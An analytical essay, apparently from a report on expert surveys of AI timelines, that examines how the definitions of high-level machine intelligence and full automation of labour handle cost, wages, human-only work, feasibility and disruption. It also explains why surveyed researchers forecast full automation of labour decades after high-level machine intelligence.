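A definition that tests each task separately can also give a different answer from a business that looks at the whole job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps and proves that the cheapest arrangement may give a step to AI however large a person's advantage on that step, depending on how well AI does the steps before and after it. For example, bringing someone in to check one figure between two automated steps may cost more than letting the machine continue. Machines could then fail HLMI's cost condition on a task that nobody would hire a person to do.

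The definition also does not allow for buyers who accept lower quality for a lower price. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Hairdressing would then be fully automated, but HLMI would not exist because the machines' haircuts would still be worse.

### Why include cost at all

Dropping the cost condition would make the definition simpler, but a demonstration at any price would then count. A machine that needed millions of dollars' worth of computing to prepare a single tax return would pass, even though it would not replace accountants. AI Impacts therefore distinguishes AI that matches people at any cost from AI that matches them at human cost. The second is what matters for whether machines replace workers, how fast the economy grows, and whether ordinary commercial AI development could accelerate itself.

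A system that did every task better than human workers but cost a thousand times as much could still alarm governments or acquire resources illegally. HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper, so someone mainly worried about such dangers would find it too late a milestone.

How much the cost condition delays the milestone depends on how expensive the first capable systems are and how quickly their price falls. If the price halved every year, a $180 machine would undercut a $40 worker in a little over two years, while one that started at a thousand times the human cost would take ten. AI Impacts considers it hard to say anything useful about the length of this delay. The cost condition therefore requires a forecast of prices as well as capability, which seems justified for a milestone that is supposed to describe the end of the need for human labour.

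### A wage that moves

The worker's $40 is a market price, and machines can change it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build their model on the rule that each piece of work goes to whichever of the two does it more cheaply. In simplified notation, a machine takes over when

r / m < w / h

where w is the hourly wage, h is how many tasks a worker completes in an hour, r is the hourly cost of the machine, and m is how many tasks it completes. Better technology raises m. But a change in w or r can reverse the result even if the machine is exactly as capable as before.

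Automation itself can lower w. As firms replace workers, more people compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall, and firms save less by replacing anyone else. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) credits this mechanism to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and cites evidence from more than a dozen countries that wages are lower where unemployment is higher. If the human cost of the example task drops from $40 to $25, the $30 machine is no longer cheaper.

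Wages can also rise. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages are then 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. A task that would otherwise cost $40 in wages would cost $35.40 in an office and $53.60 on a building site. An office machine that does the task for $38 would no longer be cheaper than a worker, but a wiring robot that does it for $45 would be. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation would raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as workers' share of output falls. Both papers deal with partial automation, in which people can still move to work that machines do badly.

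The machine's cost, r, is also unstable. A robot that can do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity may not be cheaper than the person. The economist Philip Trammell argues that if a kilowatt-hour can do so much valuable work, power companies will be able to charge a lot for it.

### Comparative advantage

People may keep paid work even if machines are better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. This depends on how much of one thing a producer must give up to make another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can review 10 contracts or process 20 invoices, while a person can review one contract or process 10 invoices, all to the same standard. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up half a contract review for each invoice it processes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. As long as machine time is scarce, more work gets done if the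 person processes invoices and the machine reviews contracts.

A comparative advantage does not guarantee good pay. In the same example, if machine time costs $60 an hour, a machine-processed invoice costs $3, so a person who processes 10 an hour can earn at most $30 an hour. If machine time falls to $6 an hour, that maximum falls to $3, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in invoices. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general point that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a wage that people can live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses. People still keep some, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the invention of the car.

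Because of comparative advantage, there may always be some task that a person will do for slightly less than a machine, if wages are free to fall. For example, a person who earns $29 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour does each one for $2.90. A machine that works twice as fast but costs $3 per invoice would fail the cost condition for HLMI.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages settle in an economy in which computers can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Machines take over everything that growth depends on, such as energy production and science, although people may still work alongside them. Some non-essential work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay entirely human. Workers who compete directly with AI earn what the computing needed to replicate their work would cost. Workers in the purely human jobs earn less than it would cost to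 replicate their work, so nobody automates those jobs. In this model machines can do everything, but they aren't cheaper than people at any task that people still do, so HLMI never arrives if it is judged at the wages of the time.

In practice, minimum wages, benefits, savings and the price of food limit how far wages can fall. Once machines can do every task for less than that minimum, they meet the condition however the labour market adjusts. Epoch AI puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a hundred. So if machines are compared with workers at the wages of the time, HLMI requires something close to the collapse of paid work, which may be more drastic than respondents had in mind.

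*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every area of competence, if they are sufficiently better at coordinating others. In one simulation, as AI becomes more competent, human coordinators move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs, while people who are merely productive lose theirs. Wages fall for both groups. Whether such an economy has reached HLMI depends on whether coordination counts as a task, since people still do it better than machines.

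### Comparing with today's wages

Holding prices and wages at today's levels avoids these problems. Trammell defines full automation as the point at which AI and robots can produce everything people consume, using inputs that "currently" cost less than people "currently" earn for the same output. Machines that meet this condition still meet it if wages later fall. The definition also separates what machines can do at today's prices from what happens to pay once they can do it, a distinction the HLMI wording doesn't make.

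On pay, economists disagree. Trammell shows that wages can rise even when machines can produce everything by themselves. One example is an economy with output

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

where K is capital, including robots, L is labour, and A and B measure the productivity of each. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output. With B and L set to 1, it equals √(AK) + 1. If AK grows from 1 to 100, the wage rises from 2 to 11 while labour's share of output falls from a half to about 9%. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that Y = AK + BL, the wage stays at B however many robots there are.

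*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise finds that labour income need not disappear as automation approaches 100% of tasks, if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough or capital grows fast enough. HLMI, however, is the point at which no tasks are left for humans.

Much of the disagreement is about land, energy and other resources that are hard to make more of. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce inputs, although workers with particular skills could still lose. The proof compares the new economy with a zone where people carry on without AI, and it no longer holds if those people have to compete with machines for land. Epoch AI expects such competition to lower wages in the long run. Trammell thinks the effect is weak for now because natural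 resources account for a small share of total spending.

Respondents can avoid this dispute by comparing the cost of machines with today's wages, and many probably do, since those are the wages they know. Others may try to estimate what people will earn in an economy full of capable machines, which is much harder. The survey combines both kinds of answer in one forecast.

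## What respondents are told to ignore: advantages of being human, and adoption

Respondents to the questionnaire must ignore three things when forecasting HLMI: aspects of tasks for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", the slowness of adoption, and any major disruption to science. The questionnaire's only example of a human advantage is being accepted as a jury member. All three instructions are worded the same in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the 2022 questionnaire, so the forecast dates from 2016, 2022 and 2023 all depend on them.

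Each instruction tells respondents to ignore an obstacle, so it should make their forecasts earlier or leave them unchanged. How much earlier depends on how large they think the obstacle is.

### What makes an advantage intrinsic

Jury service is an awkward example of an intrinsic advantage, because the advantage people have over machines is eligibility, which is set by law. Legislators and judges in England and the United States changed the rules that had long barred women from ordinary juries, and they could in principle admit machines too. One could reply that a jury exists so that members of a community can judge one of their own, which a machine could not do even if the law made it eligible. The questionnaire does not indicate which view is intended.

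The word "intrinsically" favours a strict reading, in which an advantage counts only if it would survive any change in law or custom. The jury example favours a looser reading, in which it is enough that people currently benefit from being human rather than from doing the work better.

Roles that require legal standing, such as juror or elected official, fail the strict test because laws can change. This makes little difference, since a legal ban on machines is also a barrier to adoption, which respondents are told to ignore.

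Customers' preference for a person is harder to classify. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind asks what paid work would be left if machines did every useful task more productively. The main distinction is between valuing the outcome of a task and valuing the process. A diner who likes having a human waiter values the process, but may stop caring after a few years of good service from robots. Something similar may be happening with taxis. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell observes that many people already prefer a ride with Waymo, whose cars have no driver, to one with Uber, and he expects that nearly everyone eventually will.

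Being human is a more durable advantage for a priest than for a waiter. If a church teaches that only an ordained person can administer a sacrament, a machine that says the same words has not administered it. Churches do change their teaching, but seldom because of better technology. Therapists fall somewhere in between, because some clients want relief from their symptoms and may not mind where it comes from, while others want another person to understand them.

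Contests between people pass the strict test, because a machine that enters one turns it into a different contest. Garry Kasparov wondered whether people would still play chess after a machine had beaten the world champion. They do, and Susskind quotes a *New York Times* report from late 2022 that chess had not been so popular since 1972. Art passes less clearly, because caring whether a person made it is a matter of taste. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it, but few people ask who designed their wallpaper.

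Some work consists of conveying human experience. Only someone who lived through a famine can write a survivor's memoir of it, and no change in law or custom will alter that. Volunteers in drug trials, by contrast, could lose their advantage through better science, without any change in what people want. Drug companies need them to find out what a medicine does in a human body, and a sufficiently accurate simulation could provide the same information.

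### Two readings of a nurse's job

The definition excludes "aspects of tasks", not whole tasks. In the case of nursing, a respondent who reads this narrowly would ignore only the part of each task that depends on the nurse being human, while one who reads it broadly would ignore any task for which patients would rather have a person.

| Task | What a narrow reader removes | What a broad reader removes |
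|---|---|---|
| Giving an injection | Nothing | Nothing |
| Signing for a controlled drug | The legal authority to sign | The legal authority to sign |
| Washing a patient | Nothing | The whole task |
| Calming a patient before surgery | The patient's knowledge that a person is there | The whole task |
| Telling a family that a patient has died | The fact that a person brings the news | The whole task |

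The text supports the narrow reading, under which a machine still has to notice that the patient is afraid, choose the right words and know when to stop talking. But the wording still leaves room for two narrow readers to disagree. Suppose patients calm down less when they know they are talking to a machine. One reader would say the machine does the job worse, because the patient goes into surgery more anxious. The other would say the shortfall reflects an advantage of being human, which respondents are told to ignore.

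The disagreement can move the date by years. If machines can wash patients by 2040 but can't comfort them properly until 2055, the narrow reader would date HLMI to 2055 or later, while the broad reader could date it to 2040. HLMI's date is the latest of all the tasks' dates, so excluding a task can only bring it forward or leave it unchanged. The exclusion therefore matters most if the tasks people want to keep human are the last that machines learn to do.

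Zhang and colleagues used a simpler rule in their 2019 survey, telling respondents to leave out the whole of any task "legally or culturally restricted to humans", with jury service as the example. The ESPAI excludes only a machine's acceptance as a juror, so its respondents, unlike Zhang's, have to consider whether a machine could weigh evidence. "Culturally restricted" also covers customs that could change, which avoids the argument about what is intrinsic. The exclusion mattered less in the 2019 survey because its milestone required only 90% of tasks.

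People seem to judge AI separately on different aspects of a role. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered AI for either checking compliance with moral rules or making moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants raised the idea that moral situations are too emotional, subjective or complex to do without people in 52% of answers about deciding and 33% of answers about checking. By analogy, the public might accept a machine that checks whether a trial followed the rules, but not one that votes on the verdict.

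### Whether the exclusion is circular

If machines were still failing at divorce mediation after thirty years, a respondent might conclude that mediation needs a human being, exclude it on that basis, and declare that HLMI has arrived. If respondents could exclude any lasting failure this way, nothing could show that HLMI had not been reached, and a forecast of it would mean very little.

Respondents can easily mistake a temporary limit of machines for a permanent advantage of people. In early 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate how much human involvement various computer-based tasks required (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). Mathematician and aerospace engineer were the only two occupations for which the experts mostly chose the highest level, at which an AI agent "cannot function without continuous human involvement". Less than two years later, an AI system produced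 the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. The experts were rating the AI of the time and made no claim about intrinsic advantages, but a respondent who had treated their ratings as a list of intrinsically human work would soon have had to revise it.

A blind comparison can often show whether customers prefer a person's work because it is better or because a person did it. If they prefer it without knowing who did it, the machine's work is worse and the exclusion does not apply. The exclusion covers cases where they prefer it only once they know. One of the survey's 39 tasks uses a similar test, in which a machine succeeds if listeners take its song for a new one by Taylor Swift. The machine would still succeed even if her fans refused to pay for the imitation.

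This test would make the exclusion much less circular, but it isn't part of the definition and doesn't suit every job. For example, a patient can't have a blind conversation with someone at the bedside. A machine that passed for a person there might remove the shortfall by deceiving the patient, and respondents have no guidance on whether that is allowed.

Respondents also have no list of excluded work. This is understandable, since a list would have to say which aspects of thousands of tasks to ignore, and it would date quickly as tastes changed. Without one, each respondent has to decide what to exclude. The 2016 questionnaire gave some respondents an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the question, which is probably the best place to look for evidence of what they excluded.

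### The case of the waiter

AI Impacts argues for some limit of this kind on its page about the meaning of "human-level AI". AI might be unable to compete fully for waiters' jobs just because a small group of people prefer human waiters. That would make little difference, so AI Impacts considers it too demanding to require AI to replace people in every economically useful skill.

The case for excluding advantages of being human is strong when a definition says "every task". Suppose machines serve food better and more cheaply than people in every restaurant, but 2% of diners pay extra for a human waiter. Without the exclusion, those diners could postpone HLMI forever, even though almost everything that makes the milestone interesting had already happened.

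But the argument relies on the group being small, and the exclusion applies to a group of any size. If 60% of diners insisted on a human waiter, restaurants would still employ a great many people, yet respondents would still be told to ignore that preference. AI Impacts leaves open which measure should set the bar. A threshold, such as machines being able to win 95% of spending on table service, would treat a small group differently from the 60%. It would also require respondents to forecast what customers will want, which AI researchers are not especially qualified to do.

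### Where people want a person

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School have asked the public about AI that meets a standard close to HLMI's. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first with AI as it is and then with AI that does the job better than people and for less money. Participants supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

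The public would rather not automate the remaining 42% of occupations, even if AI were flawless. Allwork.Space (2026) reports strong moral opposition to automating only about 12% of occupations, including childcare providers, clergy, artists and funeral workers.

Neither figure measures how much work the exclusion removes. Someone may object to automated fraud examiners out of worry for the human examiners' jobs, without thinking that humans have any advantage at the task. The percentages also count occupations rather than workers or wages, so clergy count as much as cashiers. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which gives a total of 23,570 ratings. That is about 25 per occupation, so the result for any single occupation is rough. People who say in a survey that they oppose automated childcare may also choose differently when they see the price. The 12%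 is probably closer than the 42% to what the definition is meant to exclude, but it is still a loose guide.

Shao and colleagues studied the preferences of workers rather than customers, asking 1,500 US workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. On average, workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, but only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Editors were the only group who mostly wanted human involvement to remain essential. The tasks for which workers considered it essential involved more communication with other people than the other tasks did, which fits the idea that human contact is part of the product.

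But most of this is weak evidence of human advantages. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might put them out of work, and neither reason makes a person better at the task. When Shao and colleagues asked how workers imagined using AI, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability, which better machines could fix, and only 16.3% (less than 5% of all participants) mentioned that it lacks human qualities.

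Answers to one 2023 question hint at how AI researchers apply the exclusion. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, disregarding the advantages of being human. They then sorted the answers into O*NET's job families. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Clergy and waiters belong to other families, so respondents apparently set such jobs aside, although they may simply have thought first of work like their own.

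### How much paid work the exclusion could cover

Today's preferences may be a poor guide to how much the advantages of being human would matter in a world with HLMI. The economist Alex Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to the "relational sector", which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, he compares this shift to the movement of 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. As machines make other goods cheap, workers would move to producing the goods that machines cannot supply.

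Forethought's essay shows how even a mild preference could have this effect. Suppose people's satisfaction is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only one, so people can live well without any human work. But prices follow the value of one more unit, and one more unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e⁻ᴷ, which shrinks rapidly as they become plentiful. If L stays at 1, because there are only so many people, the share of spending that goes to human work is

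e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 10Ke⁻ᴷ)

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In the last row, machines could have fully met the HLMI standard while people earned nearly all the income, all by doing work that the exclusion covers. HLMI would have arrived, but most people would not say that human labour had ended.

Trammell considers this possible but unlikely. Human work is not the only thing that would stay scarce. Land and other natural resources would too, and spending might shift to them instead. People's time is also limited, and a concert takes an evening that they could spend on something else. To capture this, Trammell changes the formula to

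u(K, L) = (1 − L) · N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L

where L is now the share of people's time that they spend on human-made experiences and N the quality of what machines offer. An extra hour with a human performer is worth having only if N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) is below 1. With K at 3, people would spend all their time on human performances if N were 0.8, and none if it were 2. Real tastes would not switch so abruptly, but the reasoning explains why someone who likes live music might still stop going to hear it.

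Arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up only 1.1% of US output, and wages in the sector amount to less than 0.6% of output. These figures leave out human contact in nursing, teaching and restaurants, so they are a low estimate of what the exclusion might cover.

Trammell also suggests that one could rule out the AI researchers' date for the full automation of labour "from first principles", because a concert needs human performers. This criticism is unfair to the survey, which has respondents ignore any advantage performers have from being human. But it is a useful warning against taking "full automation" in a headline to mean that nobody would have a job.

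### What counts as feasible

The instruction on feasibility separates what machines can do from what people let them do. Friis and Riley found that the public would accept more automation of cashiers' work than AI could deliver at the time, but would reject AI as a school psychologist even where it was capable. Only the cashiers' case delays HLMI, because the limit there is what machines can do.

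However, some machines go unused because they are too expensive, rather than because people are slow to adopt them. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people but cost more than a human cleaner. These robots don't meet HLMI's cost condition.

The survey's test for single tasks is reasonably clear. A leading lab must be able to automate the task within a year, whether or not it would choose to. The test sets no limit on cost.

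HLMI has no such test, and the wording of its definition and questions varies. In the questionnaire published by AI Impacts, HLMI is the point when machines "can accomplish" every task. The questions ask how likely it is that HLMI "exists", or how many years until there is a given probability of "HLMI existing". The definition of full automation of labour (FAOL), the companion milestone for occupations, uses the phrase "could be built" to describe the machines.

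"Think feasibility" and "exists" can refer to different years. Suppose that from 2040 a leading lab could, within a year, build a robot that wires houses, but no lab starts until 2050. By the single-task test, wiring is feasible in 2040, and "think feasibility" points to that year too. If HLMI requires machines that exist, it can't arrive before 2051.

The single-task test also doesn't extend easily to every task at once. If 10,000 tasks remained and each would take a hundred engineers a year to automate, a large lab could automate any one of them within a year, so each is feasible. Automating all of them in the same year would take a million engineers. A single general system that could learn all 10,000 would avoid this problem, so a respondent's answer may depend on which kind of machine they expect. FAOL's wording, "for any occupation", seems to require only that building machines for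 each occupation be feasible separately. That is more lenient than requiring all of them at once, which makes it stranger that respondents give FAOL the later date.

AI Impacts raises related questions on its page about human-level AI, such as whether the AI must have been built and whether it must be available in a certain quantity or price range. A price condition is especially hard to apply because price can depend on adoption. Household robots may cost less than a cleaner only after factories have made a million of them, and nobody will build those factories without customers. Respondents have to choose between the price of a prototype and the price after widespread adoption, even though they are supposed to ignore adoption.

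Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach for the individual milestones in their 2019 survey, asking when AI would have "achieved and made public" each one, so that outsiders could check. This should produce later dates than a question about feasibility, since somebody has to choose to do the task and then announce it. Yet for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, the 2019 dates were earlier than those from 2016. The date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. The stricter wording can't explain the earlier dates, which makes them stronger evidence that researchers' opinions changed.

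### Assuming that science continues

Because respondents assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", their HLMI forecast is conditional. To get an unconditional probability, one needs two more estimates:

P(HLMI) = P(HLMI | no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(HLMI | disruption) × P(disruption)

The 2023 survey gives only the first term on the right, 50% by 2047. If a major disruption has a 20% chance of happening in time to matter, and would cut the chance of HLMI by 2047 to 20%, the unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 44%. If there is a 40% chance of a disruption that would make HLMI by 2047 impossible, the result is 30%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the assumption matters much more to someone who doesn't consider a disruption unlikely.

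The assumption is sensible because researchers who publish at machine learning conferences probably know no more than other educated people about the chance of a world war. It lets them forecast only how hard the technical problem is, and others can combine that forecast with their own view of the risks. A government deciding what to prepare for, however, needs the unconditional probability.

It is not obvious what counts as a disruption. A nuclear war clearly counts and a bad year for research funding clearly doesn't, but a ban on training large AI models is harder to classify, because it would stop the research that matters most for HLMI while leaving the rest of science alone. Respondents who allow for such a ban might give later dates than those who assume it won't happen. The word "human" is also unclear, because human scientific activity would shrink dramatically if AI took over most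 research before HLMI arrived, though presumably nobody meant to exclude that. Respondents only have to rule out "negative" disruptions, so they can still assume that AI will speed up research.

Grace and colleagues point out that the HLMI question includes this assumption but the FAOL question does not. The questions about single tasks also leave it out, so the rule that HLMI can't be more likely than any one of its tasks holds only after adjusting for the difference. If respondents had assumed undisrupted science for single tasks too, they might have given somewhat earlier dates, which would put publishable theorems slightly more than the 2023 results' two years ahead of HLMI. The adjustment is probably small, since few people are likely to think about war when estimating when a robot will fold laundry. The chance of a serious interruption is harder to ignore over the much longer period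 that respondents foresee for FAOL.

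## Why "all occupations" is forecast decades later than "all tasks"

In the 2023 survey, respondents who forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL) gave it a 50% chance by 2116, while other respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL ought to arrive no later than HLMI, but it was forecast 69 years later.

### The two definitions

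The questionnaire that AI Impacts used in 2022 defines FAOL in two steps. An occupation counts as "fully automatable" once machines can do it without help, to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. FAOL is the point at which this holds for all occupations, in the sense that suitable machines "could be built to carry out the task". Much of this repeats the definition of HLMI, but the questions differ in several ways:

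| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| State of the machines | They "can accomplish" it | They "could be built" |
| Human-advantage exclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Reminder to ignore adoption | Once | Twice |
| Assumes undisrupted science | Yes | No |
| Earlier questions in the same block | None | Four named occupations, then one likely to be among the last |

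The FAOL definition uses the words "the task" for a whole occupation. If an occupation is a task, "every task" already includes it. If it is a collection of tasks, the conclusion is the same. Let Tᵢ again be the year in which machines first meet the standard on task i, and Oⱼ the year in which they first meet it for occupation j. Machines that can do all the tasks in an occupation can do the occupation, so

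Oⱼ ≤ max Tᵢ, for the tasks i in occupation j

FAOL arrives in the year of the last Oⱼ and HLMI in the year of the last Tᵢ. For any year t, therefore,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

FAOL could even come before HLMI. A machine might be slightly worse than an accountant at one minor task and still be the better accountant overall. A task that belongs to no occupation could also delay HLMI without delaying FAOL.

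The survey team intended the two questions to elicit the same forecast in different ways. The FAOL block in the 2022 questionnaire is titled "HLMI via jobs", and in their 2017 paper Grace and colleagues call the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI question.

### The size of the gap

FAOL has come out far behind HLMI in all three published surveys:

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
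|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Some publications give 2138 as the 2016 survey's date for full automation of labor (FAOL). The 2017 paper gives the wait as 122 years in one place (2138) and 120 in another (2136), which presumably explains why the published dates differ.

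These dates come from curves that the analysts fitted to people's answers, so the fitting could in principle have created the gap. It didn't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

| Median answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
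| Years to a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it only a 10% chance within 50 years.

The two sets of answers overlap only slightly. On the question about a 50% chance, 70% of the HLMI answers fell between 7 and 50 years, and 70% of the FAOL answers fell between 20 and 200 years. At least half of the FAOL answers were longer than about 85% of the HLMI answers.

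Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, so the results don't require any individual to have contradicted themselves. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI. If the FAOL group had been asked the HLMI question, they would very probably have given a date near 2047.

### A surgeon later than every task

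Before being asked about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do four particular jobs. The 2016 survey gives exact dates for three of them. The 2023 entries below are approximate because they rely on Grace and colleagues' ranking of the milestones.

| Milestone | 50% chance, 2016 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | By about 2035 |
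| Surgeon | 2053 | 2050 or later |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Later than surgeon |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2116 |

In 2023, one group of researchers expected machines to do every task by 2047, while another expected machines to need longer for surgery alone. The 2016 forecasts had a similar gap for AI research. Respondents who had studied in Europe gave the earliest forecast for that job, 80 years away, while the forecast for HLMI was 45 years away.

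The gap does not depend on the word "all", because even a single, familiar job, surgery, is forecast to be automated later than "every task", which should include it. So the gap can't be explained just by "all occupations" making people think of some obscure job, such as church organ tuning, that might not be automated for a century. Either people find it harder to imagine automating an occupation than the tasks it consists of, or they do not think of surgery when they read "every task".

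### Could respondents have been expecting a disaster?

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. If that assumption explained the gap between the two forecasts, respondents asked about FAOL would have to consider a disruption very likely, and we can work out how likely.

HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski reran the survey team's method and found that FAOL reaches 20% in 2051. Suppose that the two milestones are the same event and that a disruption would rule it out. If d is the chance of a disruption by about 2050,

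0.5 × (1 − d) = 0.2

which gives d = 60%. The raw medians require even more. To turn a 30% chance within 20 years into a 2% chance, a disruption in that time would have to be about 93% likely. The medians come from different people, so this is only a rough figure, but it is hard to believe that the typical machine learning researcher in 2023 thought anything of the kind.

The dates forecast for truck drivers and salespeople are early, even though those questions also lack the assumption. Its absence could still contribute slightly at the far end of the forecast.

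### Physical work, adoption and human contact

If people think of physical work only when they read about occupations, as Grace and colleagues suspect in the preprint, manual jobs should have late dates and desk jobs early ones. Surgery fits this pattern, but truck driving is physical and has an early date, while AI research involves almost no physical work and has the latest date of the four occupations. Respondents also put wiring a new house, a plainly physical task, at 2040, before HLMI. When they named jobs likely to be among the last automated, neither construction nor repair was among the five most common job families, which also counts against the explanation.

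The preprint also suggests that some people answered as if the question were about adoption, despite the instructions. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the economy rather than of what machines can do, and a respondent who pictured a world without jobs might well have given a date in the next century. The instructions make this less likely, though they don't exclude it. FAOL respondents read "Think feasibility, not adoption" at the start of the block and a second reminder after naming a last occupation.

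The forecasts for the four jobs only partly fit this explanation. Hospitals and patients might be slow to accept a robot surgeon, so people thinking about adoption would give surgery a late date. But AI companies are probably quicker than any other employer to use AI in their own research, so confusion about adoption cannot explain why AI researcher has a later date than surgeon, though it may account for some of the very late answers.

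Respondents may also have ignored the human-advantage exclusion more often for occupations than for tasks. It is easier to think that a priest must be human than that each of a priest's tasks must be done by a human. But few respondents seem to have had such jobs in mind, since many named technical and scientific work as the last to be automated.

### Whole jobs and small tasks

The word "task" suggests something short that starts with instructions and ends with a result. A job also involves noticing what needs doing, deciding what to leave undone, and dealing with the consequences. Someone who thinks of tasks and jobs this way could expect machines to do every task on a surgeon's list years before they could replace the surgeon.

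If this is what happened, the delay should be greatest for open-ended jobs. The dates fit, with sales and driving early and surgery and AI research late, but this is weak support because surgery and research may simply be harder. The 2023 survey allows a more useful comparison, between a job and a task from the same field. Respondents put the task of running a machine learning study and writing a publishable paper on it at 2042, but they put the job of AI researcher later than surgeon, so no earlier than 2050. They know this work well, so they are unlikely to have misjudged what the job involves.

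Part of that difference is reasonable. In the task, the machine receives a research question in one sentence, whereas a researcher has to find a question worth asking, and may also supervise students and apply for grants. But finding a good question and supervising a student are tasks too, and the definition of HLMI doesn't limit "every task" to assignments that somebody else has already specified. A respondent who left such work out was forecasting an easier milestone than the one in the questionnaire, so their HLMI date was too early by their own standards.

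### What happens when people think of examples

FAOL respondents had to consider five occupations before giving a date for all occupations, while HLMI respondents answered their question without a similar first step. In 2022, HLMI respondents saw the list of single tasks only afterwards, in the fifth of the survey's seven parts.

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers a way to think about the effect of such examples. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. They weigh the support that comes to mind for one description, s(A), against the support for the alternative, s(B), and arrive at the probability

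P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually think of more reasons to expect an event when the ways it could happen are listed. For example, they tend to give a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

Naming occupations such as surgery and AI research in the questionnaire adds support to "not yet", which lowers the probability of FAOL for any given year and makes the forecast date later. FAOL requires machines to master every occupation, so a single job that they can't do is enough to prevent it. Naming causes of natural death has the opposite effect on the probability of a natural death, because any one of them is enough to bring it about.

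Around 2050, the forecasts give HLMI roughly even odds and FAOL odds of one to four. If the examples fully explained this gap, thinking about those five occupations would have to multiply the odds against FAOL by about four. That seems like too large an effect, especially since respondents expected machines to master two of the occupations, truck driver and retail salesperson, soon.

Independently of support theory, the order of the questions could also push dates later by repeatedly drawing attention to the hardest case, even if respondents reason logically at each step. Someone who has just answered 50 years for AI researcher, and is then asked to name a job that will be among the last, will probably give a larger number for that job. FAOL can't come before that job is automated, so the final answer has to be at least as large.

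Changes between the surveys suggest that people do base their FAOL date on the last occupation. For respondents with fixed-probabilities questions, Grace and colleagues report how much earlier the 50% dates became between 2022 and 2023, after trimming extreme answers:

| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Surgeon | 6 | 0.3 to 12 |
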